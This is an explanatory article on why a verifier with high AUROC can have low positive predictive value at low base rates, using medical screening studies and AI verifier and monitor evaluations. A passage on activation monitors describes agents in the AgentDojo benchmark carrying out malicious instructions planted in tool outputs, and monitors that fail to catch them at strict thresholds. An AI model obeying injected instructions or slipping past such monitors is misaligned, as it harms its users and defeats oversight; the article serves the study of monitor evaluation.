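# Positive predictive value at low base rates: why a verifier with a high AUROC can approve mostly wrong outputs

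## What an approval is worth: the four counts and the formula

The positive predictive value (PPV) of a test is the share of its positive results that are correct. If 100 people test positive for a disease and 30 of them have it, the PPV is 30%. Computer scientists call this precision. PPV depends on both how accurate the test is and how common the disease is among the people who take it, so a test that works well on a ward of sick patients can give mostly false alarms when a whole population takes it.

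The same arithmetic applies to a verifier, which is anything that scores an output for correctness, such as a language model acting as a judge, a suite of software tests, a trained classifier or a person with a marking scheme. Verifiers matter in AI because a large language model can write candidate answers much faster than people can check them. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 language models in a setup where one model, the solver, writes a solution and either the same model or another one judges whether it is correct.

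Published evaluations of verifiers often report AUROC, which measures how well a verifier ranks right outputs above wrong ones. Anyone using the approved outputs needs to know the PPV, which can be 15% for a verifier with an AUROC of 0.95.

### Scores, thresholds and rates

A verifier gives each output a score, with higher scores for outputs that look more likely to be correct. The user picks a threshold, and the verifier approves outputs that score at or above it and rejects the rest. Approval is the "positive" verdict here unless otherwise noted. Some verifiers have a built-in threshold. A test suite passes or fails, and the models that Lu and colleagues tested wrote out their reasoning and then ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

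Every output is in fact either right or wrong, and the verifier either approves or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Right outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | true positives | false positives |
| Rejected | false negatives | true negatives |

Two of the standard measures are each calculated within a single column. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right outputs that the verifier approves; medical writers call it sensitivity, and machine learning papers often call it recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier approves, or one minus what medical writers call specificity. PPV is calculated from the top row and is the share of approved outputs that are right. The base rate, or prevalence, is calculated from the column totals and is the share of all outputs that are right. The formulas below write it as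 π.

Lowering the threshold makes the verifier approve more outputs, both right and wrong, so TPR and FPR rise together. Each threshold gives one pair of TPR and FPR, called the verifier's operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, from the corner where the verifier approves nothing to the corner where it approves everything. The AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a random right output scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC alone does not determine the PPV, because the PPV also depends on the base rate.

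### Ten thousand outputs

If a verifier's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) for right outputs and another of equal spread for wrong ones, an AUROC of 0.95 means that the centres of the two curves lie 2.33 standard deviations apart. A threshold that lets through 10% of wrong outputs (the FPR) is then 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the wrong outputs and 1.04 below the centre of the right ones, so 85.2% of right outputs score above it (the TPR).

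When a solver works on problems near the limit of its ability, only 2% of its outputs might be right. Of 10,000 such outputs given to this verifier, 200 are right and 9,800 are wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 170 | 980 | 1,150 |
| Rejected | 30 | 8,820 | 8,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The verifier approves 1,150 outputs, of which 170 are right, so its PPV is about 15%. The other 980 are wrong, nearly six for every right one. The verifier rejects nine in ten wrong outputs, but the full set has 49 wrong outputs for each right one, so even the tenth that it approves outnumber the right outputs.

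This verifier is still useful. It raises the share of right outputs from 2% to 15%, and only 30 of the 8,850 candidates it rejects are right. This saves most of the work for somebody who plans to check every approved output by hand. But most of the approved outputs are still wrong, so anybody who ships them unchecked will ship mostly errors.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be high even when most approvals are wrong. The verifier is correct on 8,990 of the 10,000 outputs, or about 90%, but a program that rejected every output would be correct on 98%.

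Now suppose the developers measured the same verifier, at the same threshold, on a balanced test set of 5,000 right and 5,000 wrong outputs. It approves 4,260 of the right ones and 500 of the wrong ones, so its PPV is about 89%. This is higher than the earlier 15% only because the balanced set has a larger share of right outputs.

### The formula

The table gives the general formula directly. Suppose there are N outputs. Then πN of them are right and (1 − π)N are wrong. The verifier approves TPR·πN right outputs and FPR·(1 − π)N wrong ones. PPV is the first of these divided by their sum, and N cancels:

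PPV = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

With the running numbers, the PPV is 0.852 × 0.02 / (0.852 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98), or 0.01704 / 0.11504, which is 14.8%. The formula is Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, applied to the evidence "the verifier approved". When the outputs come from a solver, π is the solver's accuracy on those problems. A verifier therefore has a higher PPV when paired with a strong solver than with a weak one, even if it judges both solvers' outputs equally well.

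Carrying a TPR and an FPR from one population to another assumes that the two rates stay the same when the base rate changes, which they may not. The psychologists Lewis and Keren made roughly this assumption about mammography, arguing that a new group of women mostly requires a new base rate. In reply, *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999) pointed out that mammography misses more cancers in younger women, who also have lower rates of breast cancer, so the TPR and the base rate both change. Verifiers have a similar problem. Lu and colleagues found that a model that is itself a strong solver tends to have a higher FPR when it judges its own solutions or those of models from its own family, so changing the solver can change the FPR as well as π. The formula is exact for the rates in the population where the verifier is used, but whether a benchmark's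 rates hold there is an empirical question.

A second way of writing the same result is often easier to use. Odds compare the number of right outputs with the number of wrong ones, so a base rate of 2% is odds of 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. Approval multiplies the first number by TPR and the second by FPR. Hence:

odds after approval = odds before × (TPR / FPR)

The ratio TPR / FPR is the likelihood ratio. In the running example it is 8.52, so an approval raises the odds from 1 to 49 to 8.52 to 49. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts odds back into a share, and 8.52 / 57.52 is again 14.8%. The odds form separates the likelihood ratio, which describes the verifier at one threshold, from the prior odds, which describe the population. The first formula mixes them together. The odds form also shows that an approval would have to multiply the prior odds by 49 to reach an even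 chance, while this one multiplies them by only 8.52.

### Where most approvals become wrong

Most approvals are wrong when the wrong ones outnumber the right ones, that is, when TPR·π is less than FPR·(1 − π). Collect the terms in π and the condition becomes:

π < FPR / (TPR + FPR)

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.10 / 0.952, or about 10.5%. Below that base rate, an approved output is more likely to be wrong than right. The table varies the base rate and keeps the operating point fixed.

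| Share of outputs that are right | PPV at TPR 85.2%, FPR 10% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 10.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

A published PPV from a balanced test set is enough to calculate the break-even base rate. On such a set, the PPV is TPR / (TPR + FPR), and the break-even base rate is one minus that PPV. For example, if a verifier has a PPV of 89.5% on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, most of its approvals will be wrong wherever fewer than 10.5% of outputs are right.

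*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) describes a shortcut for estimating PPV, which is to divide the base rate by the FPR. It works when the base rate is low, the TPR is high and false positives far outnumber true positives. In the paper's example, a routine HIV test has a base rate of 0.2%, a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 2%. The shortcut gives 10% and the full formula gives 9%. For the running example, the shortcut gives 20% instead of 14.8%, which is still low enough to show that most approvals are wrong. The shortcut never gives less than the true PPV as long as the TPR is at least as high as the FPR, so it is an upper bound.

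At a base rate of 2% and an FPR of 10%, even a verifier that approved every right output would have a PPV of only 17%. Most of its approvals would be false positives, and raising the PPV further would require a lower FPR or a higher base rate.

### Reading a rate backwards

An FPR of 10% means that the verifier approves 10% of wrong outputs. This is easy to confuse with 10% of approvals being wrong, but the FPR is a share of wrong outputs, not of approvals. In the running example, the verifier approves 980 of the 9,800 wrong outputs, and these make up 85% of its 1,150 approvals.

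Statisticians call this mistake confusion of the inverse, or the inverse fallacy. It means taking the probability of A given B for the probability of B given A. It usually occurs with base-rate neglect, which means leaving the base rate out of an estimate. Anyone who reads an FPR or a TPR as the share of approvals that are wrong or right has left π out of the calculation. The mistake is hard to notice on balanced test sets because it makes almost no difference there. With 5,000 outputs of each kind, the verifier approves 10% of the wrong outputs, and 10.5% of its approvals are wrong, so a person who has only worked with balanced data could confuse the two figures without noticing.

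The best-known evidence that experts make this error comes from medicine. *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (Eddy, 1982) examined how physicians use the result of a mammogram, an X-ray test for breast cancer, to decide whether to order a biopsy. In the version that later researchers use, 1% of the women have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who do not. The formula gives a woman with a positive result a 7.8% chance of having cancer (or 7.5% if the false positive rate is rounded to 10%, as it often is). About 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance at around 75%. They probably mistook the 80% chance of a positive result given cancer for the chance of cancer given a positive result.

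Eddy's survey was informal, so its figure of 95 in 100 is weak evidence. Later, more careful work found the same overestimate, but with widely scattered answers. Gigerenzer reports in *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care* (Association for Psychological Science) that German doctors most often answered 90%, with answers ranging from 1% to 90%. So the doctors had the numbers they needed but did not know how to combine them, rather than sharing one wrong belief about mammograms.

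In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's first 1995 experiment, 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, worked through 15 problems of this kind and wrote down their reasoning as they went. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right to the nearest percentage point and the notes showed a valid method. Of 433 answers to the standard version, which states the base rate, TPR and FPR as probabilities, 69 were correct. In 99, the student gave the TPR, sometimes adjusted by a few points. In another 39, the student only multiplied the base rate by the TPR, and in 30 the student subtracted the FPR from the TPR.

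In the running example, these errors would give PPVs of 85%, 1.7% and 75%, while the true figure is 15%. Only the second error gives a figure that is too low, because it divides the number of correct approvals by the number of all outputs instead of the number of all approvals.

### Why counts help, and how much

The same experiment tested a remedy, which was to state some versions of each problem in counts instead of probabilities: 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and 95 of the 990 without cancer also test positive. The answer is then 8 / (8 + 95). With counts, correct solutions rose from 16% to 46%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call such counts natural frequencies, because an observer would accumulate them by meeting cases one at a time. The counts already include the base rate, so readers don't have to remember to apply it separately.

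Natural frequencies also helped doctors. *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998) reports a study of 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf who estimated the PPV of four diagnostic tests. They gave the correct answer in 10% of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies. On the mammogram problem, about 2 of the 24 physicians who saw probabilities were correct (8%), compared with about 11 of the 24 who saw natural frequencies (46%). This is a small sample for such a famous result, though the improvement appeared on all four tests.

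Only some kinds of count help. A second group of students, who read "1% of women have breast cancer" instead of "the probability of breast cancer is 1%", did no better, since the percentages still have to be multiplied together. Counts taken from groups of a fixed size fail because they omit the base rate. In their 1999 reply, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage describe a researcher who tests 1,000 women with cancer and 1,000 without, and finds 800 positive results in the first group and 100 in the second. Because the researcher chose the group sizes, these counts don't show how common cancer is.

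A balanced benchmark is this kind of sample. Its results table looks like the table of 10,000 outputs above, with whole-number counts and row and column totals, but dividing the correct approvals by the total in its top row gives the PPV when half of all outputs are right. To get natural frequencies for a deployment, one has to rebuild the counts from the deployment's own base rate.

Lewis and Keren's rival explanation is that counts may help only because they state the combination outright ("8 women have cancer and test positive"), so a probability for the same combination would work just as well. The Salzburg data go against this, at least as a full explanation, because 28% of answers were correct when problems stated the combination as a probability and 50% were correct when they stated it as a count. Researchers still disagree about why the format matters, but the benefit seems well established.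 McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, pooled 90 effects from 30 papers and found a benefit on average, which shrank when both formats came with a picture.

The benefit is smaller than the early studies suggest. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which average success was 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. When Weber and colleagues examined the working of people who had been given counts, they found that many had converted them back into probabilities and then got lost in the harder calculation, apparently because school had taught them that probability problems call for probabilities. Training seems to help more than format alone. Gigerenzer reports that among 150 gynaecologists, the share who understood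 the mammogram problem rose from 21% to 87% after a one-hour lecture. They were presumably tested soon after the lecture, though, and he says that medical students forget Bayes' rule within weeks of the exam.

In one of the 1999 examples, an AIDS counsellor told a low-risk client that about 0.1% of men like him carry HIV, and that the test gives the correct result for 99.9% of infected men and 99.9% of uninfected men. When asked what a positive result would mean, the counsellor said the chance of infection would be 99.9%. The chance is actually about 50%, because out of 1,000 such men, one is infected and tests positive, and about one of the 999 uninfected men also tests positive. The break-even formula gives the same answer. With an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 99.9%, most positives are false when the base rate is below 0.1%, which is the base rate in the client's group.

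### When the positive verdict is a flag

A positive verdict indicates a problem in the HIV test, the mammogram, and many automated checks. A detector is a classifier whose positive verdict flags an item as faulty. All the formulas above hold for detectors if we replace right outputs with faulty items. The base rate is then the share of items that are faulty, TPR is the share of faulty items that the detector flags, FPR is the share of sound items that it flags, and PPV is the share of flagged items that are faulty.

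*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests tools that flag bibliography entries with fabricated or altered details. Its benchmark contains 2,526 entries, some genuine and some bad. The paper's "detection rate" is the TPR on the bad entries. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models tested, flagged 91.6% of the bad entries and 16.1% of the genuine ones. Whether a conference could use the tool depends largely on the second figure, because a person has to review every flag and nearly all the entries in an ordinary reference list are genuine.

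Treating a verifier's rejections as flags turns it into a detector of wrong outputs, but its TPR and FPR change. The verifier in the running example approves 10% of wrong outputs and 85.2% of right ones, so as a detector it flags 90% of wrong outputs (its new TPR) and 14.8% of right ones (its new FPR). The likelihood ratio drops from 8.52 to about 6.1. The AUROC stays at 0.95 because reversing the ranking and swapping the two classes leaves every comparison between a right and a wrong output unchanged.

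If 2% of 10,000 outputs are faulty, this detector flags 180 of the 200 faulty outputs and about 1,450 of the 9,800 sound ones, so the PPV of its flags is 11%. It approves the rest, about 8,350 sound outputs and 20 faulty ones, so 99.8% of its approvals are right, compared with 98% if it approved every output.

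## What an AUROC settles and what it leaves open

The verifier in the running example had a PPV of 89% on a balanced test set and 15% when 2% of outputs were right, but its AUROC was 0.95 in both cases. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on comparisons between pairs of outputs, one right and one wrong. The ratio of wrong to right outputs and the user's threshold don't affect it.

### Why the area is a ranking probability

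Suppose a verifier gives three right outputs the scores 9, 7 and 4, and four wrong outputs the scores 8, 5, 3 and 1. The right output with a 9 outscores all four wrong outputs, the one with a 7 outscores three, and the one with a 4 outscores two. So the right output scores higher in 9 of the 12 possible pairs of one right and one wrong output, or 75%.

The area under the ROC curve is the same number. As the threshold falls, the curve rises by 1/3 each time the verifier approves another right output and moves 1/4 to the right each time it approves another wrong one. The area under the curve therefore consists of four columns, each 1/4 wide, one for each wrong output. The height of a column is the share of right outputs that score above that wrong output. The four heights are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, so the area is their average, 0.75.

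The argument works for any number of outputs. Pick a wrong output at random and use its score as the threshold. The TPR at that threshold is the chance that a random right output scores higher. The FPR is the share of wrong outputs that score higher, and because the pick was random, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that a right output wins is thus the average TPR over evenly spread FPRs, which is the area under the curve. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) gives the proof in calculus, with the same change of variable from scores to FPRs. If scores can tie, half of the ties count as wins:

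AUROC = P(right scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained the area to radiologists this way in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. They also pointed out that the Wilcoxon statistic, an older measure of whether one group's values tend to exceed another's, estimates the same quantity.

If we replace each wrong output in the small example with 100 copies of itself, there are 3 right outputs and 400 wrong ones, and the base rate falls from 43% to 0.7%. Each right output still scores higher than the same share of wrong ones, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But at a threshold of 7, the verifier used to approve two right outputs and one wrong one (a PPV of 67%), and it now approves two right outputs and 100 wrong ones (a PPV of 2%). According to the manual for MedCalc, a statistics program, sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve are independent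 of prevalence, while predictive values depend heavily on it. That independence holds here because the copies are exactly as hard to judge as the originals. Real changes in the base rate often come with different problems, and an AUROC pooled over easy and hard problems can be high mainly because outputs on easy problems get higher scores.

AUROC is therefore a good way to compare two scorers on the same outputs. Accuracy and PPV depend on the choice of threshold as well as the quality of the ranking, so a strict judge and a lenient one can get different figures even if they put the outputs in the same order. Their AUROC would be the same. Researchers can also build a test set with plenty of correct outputs, which may be scarce in practice, without changing what AUROC measures.

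AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of a right and a wrong output. In most pairs, the wrong output has a middling or low score, which no sensible threshold would approve. When right outputs are rare, PPV depends on the few wrong outputs with the highest scores. These appear in only a small share of the pairs that determine AUROC, so they have little effect on it.

### The running verifier along its own curve

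In the running example, the scores of right and wrong outputs follow normal curves of equal spread. Call the distance between their centres d′ ("d-prime"), in standard deviations. The score of a random right output minus that of a random wrong one is also normally distributed, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2, because the two variances add up. The right output is ahead when this difference is above zero, so

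AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.95 requires d′/√2 = 1.645, which gives d′ = 2.33. A threshold t standard deviations above the centre of the wrong outputs has an FPR of 1 − Φ(t) and a TPR of Φ(d′ − t). The table follows the verifier to stricter thresholds, with 200 right outputs and 9,800 wrong ones as before.

| FPR | TPR | Likelihood ratio | Right outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | PPV |
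|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 8.5 | 170 | 980 | 15% |
| 5% | 75% | 15 | 150 | 490 | 23% |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 100 | 98 | 50.5% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 222 | 44 | 10 | 82% |

The same verifier, with the same AUROC and the same base rate, can have a PPV of 15% or 82%. The higher figure costs it about three quarters of the right outputs that it approved at the loosest threshold. That may be a fair price for someone who needs a single right answer and has thousands of candidates, and a poor one for someone who needs them all. (Drawing more candidates until one passes brings in more wrong outputs as well as more right ones.)

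The lower rows of the table depend heavily on the shape of the curves. With normal scores of equal spread, the likelihood ratio keeps growing as the threshold rises, because wrong outputs thin out faster than right ones. Real verifiers may not follow this pattern. A language model, for example, may give very high scores to a certain type of flawed proof. Suppose the top-scoring 1% of wrong outputs, 98 in all, scored above every right output. They appear in only 1% of the pairs, and in most of those the wrong output already scored higher, so the AUROC would fall from 0.950 to about 0.946, a change few readers of an evaluation would notice. But any threshold that approved a right output would now approve all 98 as well. The threshold that used to approve 44 right outputs and 10 wrong ones would now approve 98 wrong ones with the same 44 right ones, a PPV of 31%, and no threshold would have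 a PPV above 50.5%.

### Two verifiers with the same AUROC

Pass/fail verifiers are enough for a more extreme comparison. All outputs that such a verifier approves are tied, as are all those it rejects. If ties count as half, its AUROC is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR.

Verifier A approves 90% of correct outputs and no wrong ones. It could be a formal proof checker that rejects one correct proof in ten because the proof was badly translated into the checker's language. Its AUROC is (0.90 + 1) / 2 = 0.95. Verifier B approves every correct output and 10% of wrong ones, like a test suite that passes every correct program and one faulty program in ten. Its AUROC is (1 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.95.

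Of the running example's 10,000 outputs, A approves 180, all of them right, so its PPV is 100%. B approves 200 right outputs and 980 wrong ones, so its PPV is 17%. Finer scores would not help B if they had the same distribution among the right outputs as among the wrong ones it approves. Its ROC curve would still rise in a straight line from the origin to a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 10%. A stricter threshold on that line might approve 100 right outputs and 490 wrong ones, for the same PPV of 17%. A threshold looser than the one at the end of the line would only add wrong outputs.

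B's approvals aren't fit to ship unchecked, because 980 of the 1,180 are wrong. But B is the better choice for a researcher who will check every approval by hand and must not miss a right answer, because it approves all 200 right outputs. A rejects 20 of them, and the researcher would have to search through 9,820 rejections to find them.

### What a high AUROC does guarantee

AUROC does set a minimum on how good the best threshold can be. On the ROC plot, the likelihood ratio of a threshold is the slope of the straight line from the lower left corner to that threshold's point; *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* describes the whole curve as a summary of the likelihood ratio at every cut-off. Let s be the highest likelihood ratio that a verifier reaches at any threshold. Then TPR ≤ s·FPR everywhere, so the curve can never rise above a line of slope s, and it can't rise above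 1 either. The line reaches 1 at an FPR of 1/s. Even a curve that follows the line all the way up and then runs flat misses the triangle to the left of the line, which has width 1/s, height 1 and area 1/(2s). Hence

AUROC ≤ 1 − 1/(2s), and so s ≥ 1 / (2(1 − AUROC))

An AUROC of 0.95 guarantees that some threshold has a likelihood ratio of at least 10. Verifier B has a ratio of exactly 10, so it is the worst case and the bound can't be improved. The guaranteed minimum is 50 for an AUROC of 0.99 and 500 for 0.999. The next table converts these ratios into PPVs.

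| AUROC | Guaranteed likelihood ratio | PPV at base rate 10% | PPV at base rate 2% | PPV at base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 85% | 50.5% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 98% | 91% | 33% |

If one output in ten is correct, an AUROC of 0.95 is enough to guarantee that some threshold gives mostly correct approvals. At a base rate of 2%, it takes 0.99. At 0.1%, it takes about 0.9995, so even 0.999 is too low. At low base rates, the AUROC must exceed about 1 − π/2, where π is the base rate, for it alone to guarantee that some threshold gives a PPV of one half.

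The guarantee applies to the best threshold, which may not be the one in use. At an FPR of 10%, the verifier in the running example has a likelihood ratio of 8.5 and needs a stricter threshold to reach the guaranteed 10. The best threshold might also approve very few right outputs. If the user requires a TPR of at least t, the same geometry gives a weaker bound of (1 − t²) / (2(1 − AUROC)), which is 7.5 for an AUROC of 0.95 and a TPR of at least one half.

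A low AUROC doesn't rule out a high PPV. A verifier that ranks 10% of the right outputs above every wrong one and ranks the rest at random has an AUROC of only 0.55. But if its threshold is set to approve only that top group, it approves 20 of the 10,000 outputs, and all 20 are right.

Many users start from an FPR they can tolerate and want to know what share of the right outputs the verifier will approve. AUROC gives only a weak lower bound on that share. The ROC curve can be no higher to the left of a chosen FPR f than it is at f, and no higher than 1 to the right, so the TPR at f is at least 1 − (1 − AUROC)/f. An AUROC of 0.95 therefore guarantees a TPR of at least 50% at an FPR of 10%, but guarantees nothing at an FPR of 5% or less. In the worst case, 5% of the wrong outputs score above every right one, and any threshold strict enough to exclude them excludes every other output too.

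### Activation monitors with a false-alarm budget

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested how activation monitors perform at strict thresholds. These monitors are small classifiers that read the numbers a language model computes internally and raise an alarm at signs of trouble, so a positive verdict is a flag. Gao gave them a false-alarm budget of 5% or 10%, chose each threshold on separate calibration data to keep the FPR within the budget with 95% confidence, and then ran the test data once. Before looking at the results at these thresholds, Gao had set a minimum TPR of 80% for both budgets.

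One task was to recognise high-stakes requests to a language model. Another was to predict, before Llama-3.2-3B had written anything, whether it would refuse a request. The figures below are for monitors that combine activations with features of the visible text.

| Task | AUROC | TPR at the 5% budget | Actual FPR | TPR at the 10% budget | Actual FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
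| Refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |

Neither monitor reached a TPR of 80% at either budget. In the refusal task, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. The result was nearly the same on the other 762, with an AUROC of 0.943 and a TPR of 71% at the 5% budget.

The TPR was only 64% largely because the threshold was far stricter than the 5% FPR budget required. The actual FPR was 0.7%. Gao had only 69 harmless requests for calibration, and to be 95% confident of staying under 5% with so few, the monitor could raise an alarm only when a score exceeded all 69 of theirs. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.957 would give a TPR of about 78% at an FPR of 5% and about 48% at 0.7%, so this monitor did better at its actual operating point than the normal model predicts. Better ranking is only one way to raise the TPR. The operator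 would still have caught 64% of high-stakes requests, and could not have learned that from the AUROC.

The strict threshold would also have raised PPV. If 2% of requests were high-stakes, about two thirds of the flags would be correct at an FPR of 0.7%, though an FPR that small is hard to measure precisely. A monitor that caught 78% of high-stakes requests at the maximum allowed FPR of 5% would have a PPV of 24%, or about three false flags for every true one.

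Gao's most striking result is harder to interpret. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use software tools, a tool's output contains planted malicious instructions, and the monitor must predict whether the agent will carry them out. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but, at the 5% budget, caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out at least once. However, Gao calculated that AUROC over single attempts and applied the budget to whole cases, which had up to ten attempts each. If each of ten independent attempts has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the case has a 40% chance of at least one, so a 5% budget per case requires a much higher threshold than a 5% budget per attempt. Monitors that Gao did score case by case had AUROCs of about 0.80, which makes the poor detection less surprising. The 38 cases were also just short of the 40 that Gao had set in advance as the minimum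 for drawing a conclusion.

### Reasoning that raised accuracy and lowered recall

A cleaner test would compare two scorers that differ in one respect and check whether the overall measures and the strict threshold favor the same one. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2026) makes this comparison with language models that classify text either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The models flag unsafe prompts and responses, or answers that a source document does not support (hallucinations). The score is the probability the model gives to the label "unsafe" or "fail". The paper reports accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5, and recall (the TPR) at a threshold that keeps the FPR at or below 1%.

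In a Llama model of 8 billion parameters trained for safety classification, reasoning raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but cut recall at 1% FPR from 40.0% to 13.8%. At the default threshold, where accuracy was measured, the reasoning version flagged 15.3% of safe text, which few services could tolerate. In this case AUROC also fell, from 0.884 to 0.855, so it would have given some warning.

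The AUROC alone would not have shown how much reasoning reduced recall at a low false positive rate (FPR) for QwQ-32B, a model built to reason. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, its AUROC was 0.960 without reasoning and 0.958 with it, but its recall at 1% FPR fell from 49.7% to 19.3% with reasoning. If 2% of prompts were unsafe, half of its flags at that FPR would be right without reasoning and 28% with it.

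On hallucinations, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's average AUROC from 0.889 to 0.921, while recall at 1% FPR fell from 51.8% to 39.2%. Part of this reversal comes from averaging over six datasets. On HaluEval, which has the most weight in the average, AUROC and recall both fell, and on CovidQA both rose, with recall going from 26.6% to 70.6%. But the two measures can also move in opposite directions within one dataset. On DROP, a reading-comprehension set, reasoning raised AUROC from 0.577 to 0.828, while recall at 1% FPR went from 7.0% to 6.4%. The improvement was all at thresholds that allow too many false positives for this purpose.

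Chegini and colleagues trace the loss to overconfidence. When they stopped the models at each word of their reasoning and asked for a verdict, the probability of "unsafe" climbed steadily on false positives. For one harmless request, for a video script about making money with AI tools, it rose from 9% to 99%. Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including those of the errors, so the confident errors scored about as high as the correct flags. The strict end of the curve therefore resembles verifier B's, where raising the threshold removes true and false positives alike.

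Coarse scores have a similar effect. When QwQ-32B stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 without reasoning, its recall on the safety datasets at 1% FPR averaged 10.0%, compared with 30.6% for the label probabilities. Recall from the stated confidence was zero on several datasets. The two kinds of score still ranked the texts similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. On hallucinations, averaging the label probabilities from the runs with and without reasoning gave a recall of 58.0%, higher than either alone. These are small open models from 2024 and 2025, so the effect may differ in size in current models. Anyone who adds reasoning to a verifier can run the same comparison at their own FPR.

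### Partial AUROC

One remedy is to measure the area only where the verifier will operate. Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve between two FPRs, usually zero and some maximum α. Dividing it by α gives the average TPR over that range. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) sets the limits as two thresholds instead, and relates its version to a measure that McClish published in 1989. McClish's name also belongs to a common way of rescaling the area, which Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, write out. If A is the area up to α, then

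standardised partial AUROC = ½ (1 + (A − α²/2) / (α − α²/2))

Here α²/2 is the area for a random ranking and α is the area for a perfect one, so random scores get 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. With α = 5%, the measure distinguishes three verifiers that AUROC does not.

| Verifier | AUROC | Average TPR at FPRs up to 5% | Standardised partial AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 90% | 0.95 |
| Running example | 0.95 | 60% | 0.80 |
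| B | 0.95 | 25% | 0.62 |

The method with the higher AUROC can also do worse at low FPRs. Zhang and colleagues tested methods for detecting whether one language model derives from another, using 98 related pairs of models and 672 unrelated pairs. When all the models received plain prompts without chat formatting, an existing method had an AUROC of 0.988 and their own method, Stemma, had 0.965. But Stemma had the higher partial AUROC up to an FPR of 5% (0.952 against 0.938) and the higher TPR at an FPR of 1% (89.8% against 81.6%). The difference in TPR is modest, at eight of the 98 related pairs, but results at low FPRs matter more here because falsely accusing someone of copying a model is a serious error.

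We can use the same results to check the normal model. Zhang and colleagues report a d′ of 3.05 for Stemma and 2.71 for the existing method. If the scores were normal, the AUROCs would be 0.984 and 0.972, but the measured AUROCs rank the two methods in the opposite order. The normal curves of the running example simplify the arithmetic, but they are not a reliable way to calculate a real verifier's TPR at a strict threshold from its AUROC.

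Developers can train for partial AUROC as well as report it, but results so far are mixed. Gao retrained the activation-only refusal monitor to maximise the area up to an FPR of 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its TPR at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. However, Gao had already seen the test results before retraining the monitor, and a version aimed at the 5% budget reduced the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%.

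Partial AUROC is still an average over thresholds, and someone has to choose α. Like the full area, it does not account for the base rate. (The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the test set's base rate, and researchers disagree about whether that makes it a better summary.) For the verifier in the running example, false positive rates up to 5% include one threshold with a PPV of 23% and another with a PPV of 82% when 2% of outputs are right. When 0.1% are right, the PPVs at those thresholds are 1.5% and 18%.

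## Estimating the base rate where the verifier will be used

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so anyone calculating a PPV has to estimate the base rate separately. The share of correct outputs in the test set is the easiest estimate to get, but it usually differs from the share where the verifier will be used.

### Why the test set has a different mix

Researchers often deliberately balance a test set between right and wrong answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 64 answers to each problem from each of 15 language models, then had verifiers judge eight of the 64, four right and four wrong where there were enough of each. Balancing measures both TPR and FPR efficiently, but it fixes the base rate near 50% whatever the model's real accuracy.

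Choosing solvable problems has a similar effect. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) studied when a model's reasoning begins to help. Problems that the model always or never solves can't show this, so Bulut screened a set of mathematics problems for intermediate difficulty. A company that installs a verifier can't screen its customers' questions this way, and some of those questions may be far too hard for the model.

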